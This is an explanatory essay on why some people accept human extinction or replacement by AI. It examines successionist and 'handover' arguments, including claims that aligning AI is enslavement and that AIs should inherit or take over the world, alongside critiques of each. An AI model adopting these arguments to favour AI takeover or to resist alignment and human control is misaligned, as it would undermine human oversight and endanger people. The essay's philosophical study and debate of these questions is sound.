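# Why some people accept human extinction or replacement by AI, and whether technology makes people nihilistic

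## Acceptance, nihilism and fatalism defined

Philosophers disagree about how bad human extinction would be. Some AI researchers and technology executives have said that it might be acceptable, or even good, if artificial minds carried on in humanity's place. The words "nihilist" and "fatalist" have fairly exact meanings, and neither fits everyone who has said something like this.

At his birthday party in July 2015, Elon Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) described the argument in *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article that drew on interviews with people including two of the guests. Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. He said many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Page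 called him a "speciesist", meaning a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

Musk gave a starker account in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that it "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk also claimed that OpenAI exists because of the insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit rather than Page's opinions. Another account appears in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life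 3.0*, which a *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, cites for Page's "passionate" argument that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

These accounts give different years. The essay says 2017, while Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, relays a biography of Musk that describes a quarrel over whether AI could replace humans at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Perhaps there was more than one conversation. All the accounts are other people's reports of Page, and they differ in content, which matters more than the date. Predicting a merger, calling digital life desirable and calling the death of everyone fine are separate opinions, and a person could hold any one of them and reject the other two.

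### Endorsement, indifference and resignation

A person accepts an outcome, such as human extinction, if they think it is good, don't care whether it happens, or see no point in resisting it. Suppose they could prevent the outcome by pressing a button, without harming anyone. Someone who endorses the outcome would not press the button, because that would prevent something good. An indifferent person would have no reason either to press it or to leave it alone. A resigned person would press it immediately, because they are resigned only in the belief that no such button exists.

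Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Alberta, comes close to endorsement. The *Wall Street Journal* essayist asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the passage that Slashdot excerpts, Sutton said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". His answer is conditional, so somebody could agree with it while thinking the condition false.

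The plainest statement of indifference appears on a website of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technological progress to go as fast as possible. The statement expresses "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure" and is quoted in Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024).

Teslo (2026) gives an example of resignation in *Handing over humanity*, which describes her conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He expected a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, to end up ruling humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence any longer and saw no alternative. He added that this was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Describing him simply as "accepting" the end of human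 control would leave out that he didn't prefer it and that he feared extinction more.

People can also combine these attitudes. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts the spread of ideologies that present replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Someone who thinks an outcome is both good and unstoppable holds two separate beliefs, and might give up either one and keep the other.

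### The outcomes

"Extinction", like "fine", can mean different things. At one extreme, everyone dies suddenly in a war, a pandemic or an attack by a hostile AI, which cuts short every current life and prevents all later ones. Humanity could instead dwindle over generations because people had few children, without anyone being killed. An antinatalist, who thinks it wrong to bring people into existence, could welcome this gradual decline but be appalled by everyone dying suddenly.

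The human species could also end in two ways without its lineage ending. Descendants might change gradually, for instance through genetic alteration, until nobody would call them human. Or living people might merge with AI by connecting their brains to machines or moving their minds entirely into computers. Replacement instead means that AI systems take humanity's place, and humans die out or no longer affect what happens. The term covers any way this could happen, including massacre and slow decline.

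People's willingness to accept human extinction or replacement depends greatly on how it happens. Alexander's 2024 essay has a hopeful story in which AIs and people live together in peace, some of them merge, and the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while the remaining humans stay on Earth or die out. He contrasts this with a story in which an AI with no consciousness kills everyone to make paperclips. But he does not think that giving the successors consciousness, art and philosophy would remove every objection. If an advanced alien fleet were coming to kill humanity and take the Earth, he expects that even Page would side with the humans. Alexander explains that the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property, and he says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace people by force. This seems right, but it shows only that killing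 is an additional wrong, and it leaves open whether anything is lost when nobody is killed.

Merger with AI is the outcome people most easily mistake for survival or for extinction, depending on their sympathies. Alexander doubts that it would happen by default. He notes that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but then the humans stopped adding anything. If he is right, a merger might be a short stage on the way to replacement. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) complains that many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves, to take over from the biological species. Torres counts that as a wish for human extinction, though the people who want it would presumably say that they intend to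 survive. The two sides agree about what would happen but disagree about whether a transformed person is still one of us.

### Successionism and handover

Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humanity, even if humans go extinct as a result. It is a claim about what ought to happen, so predicting that AI will take over does not make someone a successionist. In a definition for the news site *Vox*, which Torres quotes, Sigal Samuel writes that successionists also believe it is wrong to hold the machines back, or even to align them with human values. Aligning an AI means making it pursue the goals that people intend. The arguments for successionism mostly concern the moral worth of digital minds.

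In October 2026 Alexander returned to the subject on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, because he thought critics were conflating two ideas. "True successionism", as he calls it, holds that AIs should take over by killing humans or overriding their interests. He regards it as a short description of what AI safety work exists to prevent. "Handoverism" holds that humans should put their own interests first, and that aligned AIs might serve those interests well if put in charge. Humans would survive such a handover, and Alexander finds the view plausible.

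Alexander sees government as a provider of services such as public order and coordination, and he sees no reason to keep humans in those jobs if AI does them better. He also worries about tyranny. A would-be dictator today needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce his orders, and both can refuse. Once AI does the work and the fighting, whoever commands the machines escapes that check. Alexander's mildest proposal is therefore to make military AIs loyal to democracy itself, above any president or committee. In stronger versions, voters elect an AI as president, or each citizen's personal AI negotiates laws with everyone else's. The main objection is that people would lose charge of their own affairs even under a kind ruler. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* that each decision to delegate can be sensible, but together they can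 leave humans comfortable and no longer in control. For Ball, the right to govern never depended on being the cleverest, since nobody loses his standing as a citizen because a neighbour has better judgement. Alexander suspects that such discomfort comes from a nationalist wish to see one's own kind on top. That does not fully answer Ball's point about self-government, and Alexander concedes that relying on AI soldiers would be harder to reverse than relying on human ones.

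In late 2026, people argued publicly over who favours handover. In November the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humans will and should safely hand over authority. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and the company's denial. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a post in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the report. He wrote that turning governance over to AI, like autocracy, is a bad idea because no gain in efficiency justifies giving up legitimacy and self-determination. He also complained that people confuse handing over government with letting an AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. On 5 December, Williams (2026) answered in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe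 him* that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, found Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz himself complains that the companies have no worked-out alternative. He thinks every plan he knows of for living alongside superintelligent AI is either a handover or at least as bad, except not building it.

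This dispute is partly about what a word means. Williams means giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species, whereas Alexander's mildest version is an army that refuses to take part in a coup. A person could well want the second and reject the first. Nobody named in the dispute is defending successionism. In practice, though, a handover could become a replacement if the AIs in charge stopped serving people, or if people came to matter as little as Ball fears. A supporter of handover would call that a disaster, but a successionist might not.

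### Four kinds of nihilism

In *Does Technology Induce Nihilism?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes several kinds of nihilism. Metaphysical nihilism is the belief that nothing has value, meaning or moral force. On this view the sentence "torture is forbidden" is false, because there are no facts about what is forbidden. Practical nihilism is living as if nothing mattered, whatever one believes. A person can be one kind of nihilist without being the other. A nurse who thinks that no act is really better than another, but still sits up all night with a frightened patient, is only a metaphysical nihilist. Danaher's own example of this combination is Albert Camus, who held that existence is absurd and urged people to play the game as best they could. Someone is only a practical nihilist if he is sure that kindness is good but neglects his friends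 and his work because he cannot see what difference any of it makes.

Danaher also takes the terms "passive nihilism" and "active nihilism" from the philosopher Nolen Gertz, who draws on Nietzsche and argues that digital technology encourages the passive kind. Passive nihilists adopt the values around them because choosing their own seems pointless. For example, a graduate might enter the same profession as his classmates and want the same flat, and so look ambitious, while believing that one life is as empty as another. Active nihilists also believe there are no values to discover, but they examine the ones they grew up with and decide which to live by. A woman might drop her family's concern with status but keep its honesty, and regard this as purely her own choice. Gertz prefers active nihilism, and Danaher reasonably asks how he can justify that, since a metaphysical nihilist can't appeal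 to facts about what is better or worse. Calling the preference a matter of taste would considerably weaken Gertz's criticism.

A successionist cannot consistently be a metaphysical nihilist, because calling replacement a "desirable next step" or speaking of "the best universe" makes a claim about value. Nor does metaphysical nihilism by itself make extinction acceptable. If there are no moral facts, "extinction is permissible" is no truer than "extinction is wrong", and someone like Camus could keep fighting for humanity without believing there was an objective moral reason to do so. Passive nihilism is only loosely connected to acceptance. A passive nihilist would probably start calling replacement natural if colleagues did, and would stop just as easily among people who found the idea monstrous.

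### Fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, so trying to prevent it is useless. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent is not a fatalist if she thinks a treaty would lower it. A person who believes that every event has a cause need not be a fatalist either, because he can count his own efforts among the causes.

Fatalism is a belief about what people can change, while nihilism is a belief about what is worth changing, and a person can hold either one without the other. A grandmother who believes that the hour of her death is already fixed may refuse to wear a seat belt, but she is not a nihilist if she loves her grandchildren and cares about a great deal else. A man who thinks nothing matters may see no reason to buy a new battery for his smoke alarm, even though he knows it could save his life. He is a nihilist who understands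 what he can change. Teslo's acquaintance resembles the grandmother, because he has strong preferences about the future but thinks they make no difference to whether superintelligence arrives.

Much of what sounds like fatalism about AI is something weaker. Ball describes some people who are resigned to the end of human primacy as inevitable, and others who sincerely oppose it but cannot think of a plausible alternative. The second group need not believe that no alternative exists. In a remark that thezvi quotes, Teslo says that some of the people building AI feel unable to stop on their own and want an outside force to stop them. They are perhaps right to doubt themselves in a competitive industry, but they still believe that somebody else could act. An accelerationist website that Alexander quotes describes technological progress as inevitable and in the same passage calls for accelerating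 it, which makes sense only if people can at least change the timing.

Knowing only that someone accepts extinction is not very informative. We would also need to know which outcome they have in mind and whether they would choose to bring it about, how many people hold each combination of views, and how many of those people are building the AI systems in question. Their reasons matter too. Arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have first felt discomfort, distrust of other humans or helplessness, and adopted the arguments afterwards. Whether technology makes people nihilistic is harder to test than any of these questions, because many technologists could hold such views without technology having caused them. To show that technology weakens the wish for humanity to continue, a study would have to find that people's concern for human survival falls because of the technology they use.

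## The arguments for accepting extinction or replacement

Some people accept human extinction or replacement because an argument persuaded them. Philosophers and AI researchers have offered several such arguments. Some support a world with nobody in it and others a world full of artificial minds, so anyone convinced by one probably has to reject another.

### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), argues that coming into existence always harms the person who does. He was answering critics of his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), a central text of antinatalism. His argument compares a world in which a person exists with a world in which that person never exists.

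| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

The bottom-right cell is the unusual one. If X exists and is deprived of a pleasure, that is bad for X, but if X never exists, nobody is deprived. Benatar thinks the absence of pain, by contrast, is good even when nobody is there to enjoy it. He uses "good" to mean better than the pain X would have had, judged by the interests X would have had, and "not bad" to mean no worse than the pleasure X would have had.

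1. If X never exists, X escapes pain, and that is better for X than suffering it.
2. If X never exists, X has no pleasure, but that is no worse for X than having it, because the lack deprives nobody.
3. So never existing is better for X in one way and worse in none.
4. Every human life contains some pain.
5. So creating a person always harms that person.
6. It is wrong to inflict this harm, so people should not have children.

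If everyone acted on this, humanity would die out. Benatar writes in the abstract of his book, quoted on the blog For the Love of Wisdom, that it would be better if humanity became extinct for lack of new people. He does not recommend killing anyone, because he is comparing existing with never having existed, and people who are already alive have an interest in staying alive. Critics have argued that his view commits him to endorsing suicide or the destruction of the species. Kaila Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds his answers to both charges persuasive, although she rejects his main argument.

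Benatar suspects that people accept the four cells until they see what they imply, so he supports them with four judgements that most people share. A couple who know their child would live in misery have a duty not to have it, but a couple whose child would be happy have no duty to have it. It is odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to refrain because the child would suffer. Parents can regret, for their child's sake, having created a miserable life, but nobody can regret for a child's sake that the child never existed. And we are sad about distant strangers who suffer, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Benatar claims that his asymmetry explains all four judgements.

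The main objection is that the argument ignores how much pleasure and pain a life contains. Benatar discusses a case from the philosopher David Boonin, in which a "Lucky Child" will have a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. On Benatar's view, the parents still harm this child, and would do so even if the pain were a single unit. Thaddeus Metz, another critic, objects that we surely need to know the amounts before deciding. Benatar replies that the amounts are irrelevant to anyone who accepts the four cells, since no amount of pleasure is an advantage over its absence when the absence deprives nobody. A critic must therefore reject one of the cells and find another explanation of the four judgements.

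It is hard to explain why we would have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones. Rivka Weinberg thinks Benatar's conclusion is probably right but has "yet to find an argument to support it". She proposes that interests depend on existing, so failing to create a happy child sets back nobody's interests and there is no duty to create one. Benatar points out that by the same reasoning, declining to create a miserable child advances nobody's interests, so there would be no duty to decline either. Elizabeth Harman suggests that our reasons to avoid causing suffering are stronger than our reasons to cause pleasure. Draper answers that this does not explain why we have a much stronger reason to give an existing person extra decades of happiness than to create a new person who would enjoy the same decades.

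Draper herself accepts all four cells but denies that the conclusion follows. She proposes that pain is bad unconditionally, while pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time. Suppose a woman, Jane, would have an excellent life. If she exists, her pleasure has value and far outweighs her pain, so by those standards existing is better. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value and only the pain counts, so by those standards never existing is better. Draper sees no reason to privilege either set of standards, and concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Benatar could restore his conclusion by insisting on only the standards that apply whether or not Jane exists, but then an excellent life would be worse than none, which is the result that made people doubt the argument.

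Campbell Brown, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, finds an inconsistency in Benatar's view. Benatar has written that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with only good in it. Two painless lives, one with more pleasure than the other, would then each be as good as never existing, and so as good as each other. Yet Benatar's view also seems to imply that the more pleasant life is better. Draper's incomparability would remove the contradiction, because two things can both be incomparable with a third and still differ in value, but it would also remove the claim that never existing is better.

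The asymmetry therefore explains why nobody has a duty to create happy people more convincingly than it proves that existence harms them. Benatar argues separately that human lives contain so much harm that avoiding it should come first, and a critic of the asymmetry might still accept that argument. Even if the asymmetry holds, it does not quite establish that extinction is better overall because, as Draper notes, Benatar asks only what is better for the person who might be created, and leaves open whether that person, if happy, would improve the world in some other way.

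Antinatalist arguments don't help successionists. By their logic, if AIs could feel any pain, creating them would harm them just as creating humans harms humans, and creating trillions of them would be a catastrophe. An antinatalist who accepts human extinction should want any machines that remain to have no feelings.

### Whether extinction wrongs anybody

A person can think extinction acceptable without thinking that existence is a harm. On the person-affecting view, as philosophers call it, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. The political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatise them psychologically. She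 then applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She argues that contractualists can admit only the pain, the deaths and the trauma as reasons. For a painless end, an argument along these lines would be:

1. An act is wrong only if somebody could reasonably object to it on their own behalf.
2. People who never exist cannot object to anything, including never having existed.
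3. Humanity could die out without anyone suffering, dying early or being distressed.
4. So an extinction of that kind would not be wrong.

The conclusion that a childless end would be permissible is much weaker than Benatar's view that it would be better than the alternative. The argument also doesn't excuse war, a pandemic or killing by AI, since these would kill people who have every reason to object.

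The Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that gives priority to preventing suffering, imagines a painless extinction in which everyone freely decides not to have children. Robots without feelings look after people when they are old, and people know that humanity will end and prefer that to the alternative. If anything is wrong with this world, it isn't harm to its inhabitants. Many people will still feel that something is wrong, perhaps because of all the music and science that will never exist. A contractualist has to say that, despite this feeling, no one has a complaint.

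Requiring a complainant may excuse too much. Suppose a government can either conserve its resources or burn through them. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries entirely different people would be alive under one policy than under the other. If people in the depleted world have hard lives that are still worth living, the government's choice hasn't made any of them worse off, because they would never have been born if it had conserved. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people think that burning through everything would still be wrong. A contractualist may reply that the people in the depleted world can object to having been treated carelessly, even if it left them no worse off. On this view, only people who will exist some day can have complaints. That seems reasonable, but it has the odd consequence that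 leaving our descendants a poor world would wrong them, while leaving no descendants at all would wrong nobody.

Samuel Scheffler challenges the idea that extinction could be painless. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2012), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so humanity ends without anyone dying early. Scheffler thinks many people in these situations would lose enthusiasm for what they were doing. A researcher who expects a cure for cancer to take eighty years would have little reason to carry on, and even writing a novel or restoring a building might seem pointless. He concludes that in some ways the future existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

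If he is right, extinction would damage the lives of the last people even if nobody physically harmed them, and a contractualist can count that damage. But his claim is a conjecture about how people would react. People who follow astronomy already know that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, yet they still look for cures and restore buildings. Perhaps an end a billion years away is too remote to bother anyone. People in a world without children might also adjust, as old people do when they stop planning for the next decade and pay more attention to the garden.

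Scheffler's argument is also relevant to replacement, because AI successors could continue some human projects. A mathematician might be content for a machine to finish her proof, but a grandfather teaching his grandchildren a dying language probably wouldn't feel that a machine speaking it perfectly was what he had been working for.

### The argument from total value

Successionists care about minds that don't exist yet. Their main argument is that a future full of AIs could contain far more of whatever makes life good. Sigal Samuel describes one version in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. At a 2025 symposium, he suggested that the capacity for experience and moral value may be the most precious thing in the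 universe. He compares this capacity to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asks whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine.

The argument needs more premises than the image suggests.

1. AIs can have experiences, which matter as much as similar human experiences do.
2. Welfare adds up across beings, including those who do not exist yet, and a larger total is better.
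3. AIs could have much more welfare in total than humans.
4. Nothing else of value disappears when humanity does.
5. Humans would use resources that could produce more welfare if AIs had them.
6. So it would be better if AIs replaced humans.

Total welfare is the number of minds alive at any time, multiplied by the welfare each has in a year and by the number of years the population lasts.

| | Minds | Welfare per year | Years | Total |
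|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 billion | 5 | 1 million | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| AIs | 1 trillion | 8 | 100 million | 8 × 10²⁰ |

The AI total is 16,000 times the human one, mostly because there are a hundred times as many AIs and they exist for a hundred times as long. Each AI has only 1.6 times as much welfare as a human, so someone who thinks that only the quality of lives matters, and not their number, would see a modest improvement.

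The argument depends on the AIs having experiences. If they have none, their total welfare is zero, however intelligent they are. A successionist might answer that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of experience gives an expected total 16 times the human one. Most people would hesitate to give up a future they know has value for such a small chance of a better one. The successionist is also assuming that the experiences would be pleasant. If each AI instead had a welfare of −1 a year, the total would be −10²⁰, a loss 2,000 times as large as all the good in the human future.

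Simply adding up welfare also makes killing seem to matter very little. Suppose the AIs came to power by killing all eight billion people now alive, each of whom lost forty years of life at a welfare of 5 per year. The loss would be 1.6 × 10¹², or two billionths of the AIs' total welfare. Successionists can say that killing is wrong whatever it achieves, and many do reject violence, but then they no longer believe that total welfare alone determines what we should do.

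The total-value argument supports extinction only if humans would take up a substantial share of the available space, for instance if everyone has to stay on Earth. Many people overlook this premise. A large AI population is compatible with human survival unless the two compete for resources. If keeping humans used up a hundred-thousandth of what the AIs would otherwise have, the AIs' total value would fall by 8 × 10¹⁵, but the humans would add 5 × 10¹⁶, about six times as much. In a universe with plenty of room, the argument therefore supports creating AIs and keeping the humans as well.

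Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the most careful philosophical case for replacement, and it does not rely on adding up welfare. Shiller assumes that land, energy and raw materials on this planet are in short supply. He also assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant trait we want, including love and artistic insight, but without human vices, ageing or disease. He then argues that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. He concludes that once artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans, and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them.

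Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humans would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the good and decent thing for our species to do, but he does not say that anyone has a duty to do it or that anyone should stop people from having children.

Shiller's defence of helping future generations starts from the non-identity problem. Most people agree that we shouldn't seriously harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. But our choices determine which people will exist, so we can rarely make any particular future person worse off. Shiller infers that the duty not to harm the future must be a duty not to choose the worse of two possible populations, and it is hard to see how that differs from a duty to choose the better one. Benatar would reject the inference because he thinks misery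 and happiness do not weigh equally when we decide whom to create. Shiller cites Benatar's book only for its bleak account of how human lives go.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He replies that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that we should improve humans instead. He replies that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing bodies and minds that weren't designed to be repaired. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, but he allows that a token number of humans might live on in small communities, in which case humanity would not be extinct and the dispute would be about how many humans there should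 be.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, had already argued that building intelligent machines and then bringing about our own extinction would be the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth. Shiller, by contrast, says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animals, whose lives contain immense suffering, and give their resources to artificial creatures. Anyone who finds this absurd has some reason to re-examine the premises. Shiller says readers may treat his argument as a reductio, a demonstration that at least one of its assumptions must be false.

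### Whether humanity has value of its own

Much of the disagreement is about the premise that nothing extra is lost when humanity ends. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns asks what people want to preserve when they say they want humanity to survive. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species would still exist, but without complex language, art or science, and she thinks many people would say that humanity had ended. This suggests that they value human abilities more than human bodies.

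If so, that is awkward for anyone who wants to prevent extinction, because an AI might do the same things. Finneron-Burns notes that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written influentially on extinction risk, defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Toby Ord, another such philosopher, says his use of the word should include any new moral agents we create. On these definitions, humanity could survive even if AIs replaced every human being.

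Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, holds that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He argues that cherishing something in this way does not commit us to wanting more of it. In Finneron-Burns's example, someone can love the Great Sphinx and want it to last without wishing for a second one. If humanity is valuable in this way, the total-value argument is mistaken in treating lives as quantities to increase. But Frick explains humanity's value by its capacities for language, reason, morality and art, so a successionist could say that artificial minds with the same capacities would have final value too.

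Finneron-Burns therefore includes human bodies in her definition, along with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why bodies matter, she uses Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Which species writes symphonies may not matter from the cosmic point of view, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. On her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans simply to go extinct.

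Shiller would call this attachment to humanity a bias. He points out that attachment to one's own kind also leads people to favour their own sex or race. The comparison has some force, since people have used "they aren't like us" to justify a great deal of cruelty. But a man can refuse to exchange his old dog for a healthier, friendlier one without misjudging which dog is better or wronging the one he turns down. Wanting humanity to continue is similar, as long as the successors do not exist. It would be harder to defend if conscious AIs already existed and humans kept them in misery for their own convenience.

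Samuel gives a related reply in *Vox*. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to humans. She is right that Faggella's flame has to be good for someone. But if AIs can have experiences, their lives would be valuable to them, so her principle favours humans only if we add that nobody can lose by never existing. Existing humans would then have everything to lose, while the AIs we declined to create would lose nothing. This is a good reply to the total-value argument, but the same assumption leads Finneron-Burns to say that people who would never be born give us no reason to prevent a painless extinction. Someone who uses it against successionism may have to accept that it would be permissible for humanity to choose to die out.

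### The argument from descent

Some successionists don't count welfare at all. They regard AIs as our children, and think parents should be glad when their children surpass them.

1. People should let their descendants inherit the world, even descendants who are very different from them.
2. A descendant is anything that inherits one's features, through genes or through culture.
3. AIs inherit human culture.
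4. So people should let AIs inherit the world.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the idea famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw a world where the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but insisted that this would not be oblivion. He compared the machines of his day to newborns that needed parental care, and predicted that within a century they would become as complex as humans, and then more so. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he loosely compared the development of robots to evolution. He considered industrial machines as flexible as single-celled organisms and predicted that robots would learn like mammals within about fifty years.

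The economist Robin Hanson states the claim about descendants most exactly in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Evolved creatures, he says, are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He defines a descendant by a general theory of selection, in which things tend to cause similar things to exist later, whether through DNA, culture or some other means. If you write a novel that leads others to write similar novels, those novels and their authors are your descendants in this sense. A pebble that you kick into other pebbles also starts a lineage, though a short and worthless one. Hanson thinks AIs are especially worthy descendants because they are absorbing nearly all of our culture that they can. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he complains that people who demand complete alignment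 want AIs "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He sees no reason to expect AIs to kill everyone any time soon.

Readers who commented on Hanson's post accepted that one can define "descendants" this way, but asked why they should care about descendants in that sense. People love particular children, and they feel attached to humanity because of what humans share. It does not follow that they have the same reason to love whatever else fits a broader definition. An AI that drove our human descendants to extinction would also do badly by Hanson's own standard, since he says that the descendants most worth indulging include those who "least hurt other descendants".

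Richard Sutton puts more weight on our attitude toward AIs. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it seems to him that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them, or decide that they are not us and feel horror. He warned against the feeling that we should always come first because we were here first. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that in some contexts we might regard them more as citizens than as tools.

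Patel replied that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, but we would hesitate to hand power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Parents may not be entitled to decide that their son will become president, but they do try to raise him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Patel thinks we should treat AI similarly, which makes the comparison with children an argument for alignment. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said this does not stop people from giving their children a good education. Patel's argument seems stronger to me, since the parents Sutton admires try to shape their children's characters.

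### Consent and the likely successor

Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary. Taken strictly, this is a severe restriction. Jan Kulveit observes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so anyone seeking succession would mostly have to use force or trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to decide this for all the humans who might come after them. Shiller's proposal respects consent, so it may never lead to extinction. He allows that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have, and a few thousand people who kept having human children would be enough to sustain the species.

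Kulveit's best objection is that even if some form of succession might one day be desirable, the form we are likely to get if we do nothing to prevent it may not be good. Successionists often argue that succession could be good and then write as though they had shown that the likely form would be. Shiller, for example, stipulates that we can design artificial creatures to be wise, loving and healthy. But companies train AI systems to be useful and to sell, and nobody has shown that such systems will be conscious, let alone happy. Kulveit also worries that we understand consciousness and value so poorly that replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy something valuable we had not yet recognised.

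He would rather humans became much wiser, individually and collectively, before deciding about succession. The total-value argument strongly supports this advice. In the invented example the AIs last for 100 million years, so waiting a thousand years to find out whether they can feel anything would lose only about one part in 100,000 of their total value, and could avoid a future that is worthless or full of suffering. A successionist who still wants to hurry needs another reason, such as a belief that humanity will destroy itself first or that somebody less careful will build the successor anyway.

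## How many people hold these views

Few people have read Benatar or Shiller, and philosophy probably has little influence on most opinions about extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed ordinary people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They ran three surveys and two experiments between July 2022 and March 2024. Each survey asked whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct in the next 100 years.

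| Sample | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| US, March 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The participants came from online survey panels, so they don't represent either country's population. The Chinese group, for instance, had an average age of 35, and only 38% of them were women.

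Most participants imagined a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive. Benatar doesn't recommend anything like that, so an antinatalist who imagined it might well have answered "bad". On average, participants considered even a painless extinction bad, though less bad than a painful one. They gave the most weight to three reasons: extinction would destroy all human progress, it would break a duty to protect future generations, and it would hurt the people who died. A contractualist like Finneron-Burns would accept only the pain as a reason, so most of these people seem to object to extinction on grounds that her theory excludes.

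The "neither" answers are harder to interpret. Some people who gave them may not care. Others may have been undecided or thought that it depends on how humanity ends, and the 2024 survey had no "don't know" option. The survey therefore doesn't show that a quarter of Americans are indifferent to extinction.

### How reliable the small percentages are

In the first US survey, 6.5% of 185 people is 12 respondents, so a slightly different sample could easily have produced 4% or 9%. The 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 samples out of 100, runs from about 4% to 11% for this survey. For the 13 Chinese respondents who answered "good", it runs from about 5% to 15%. The two ranges overlap so much that the surveys give no good reason to think extinction is more popular in China.

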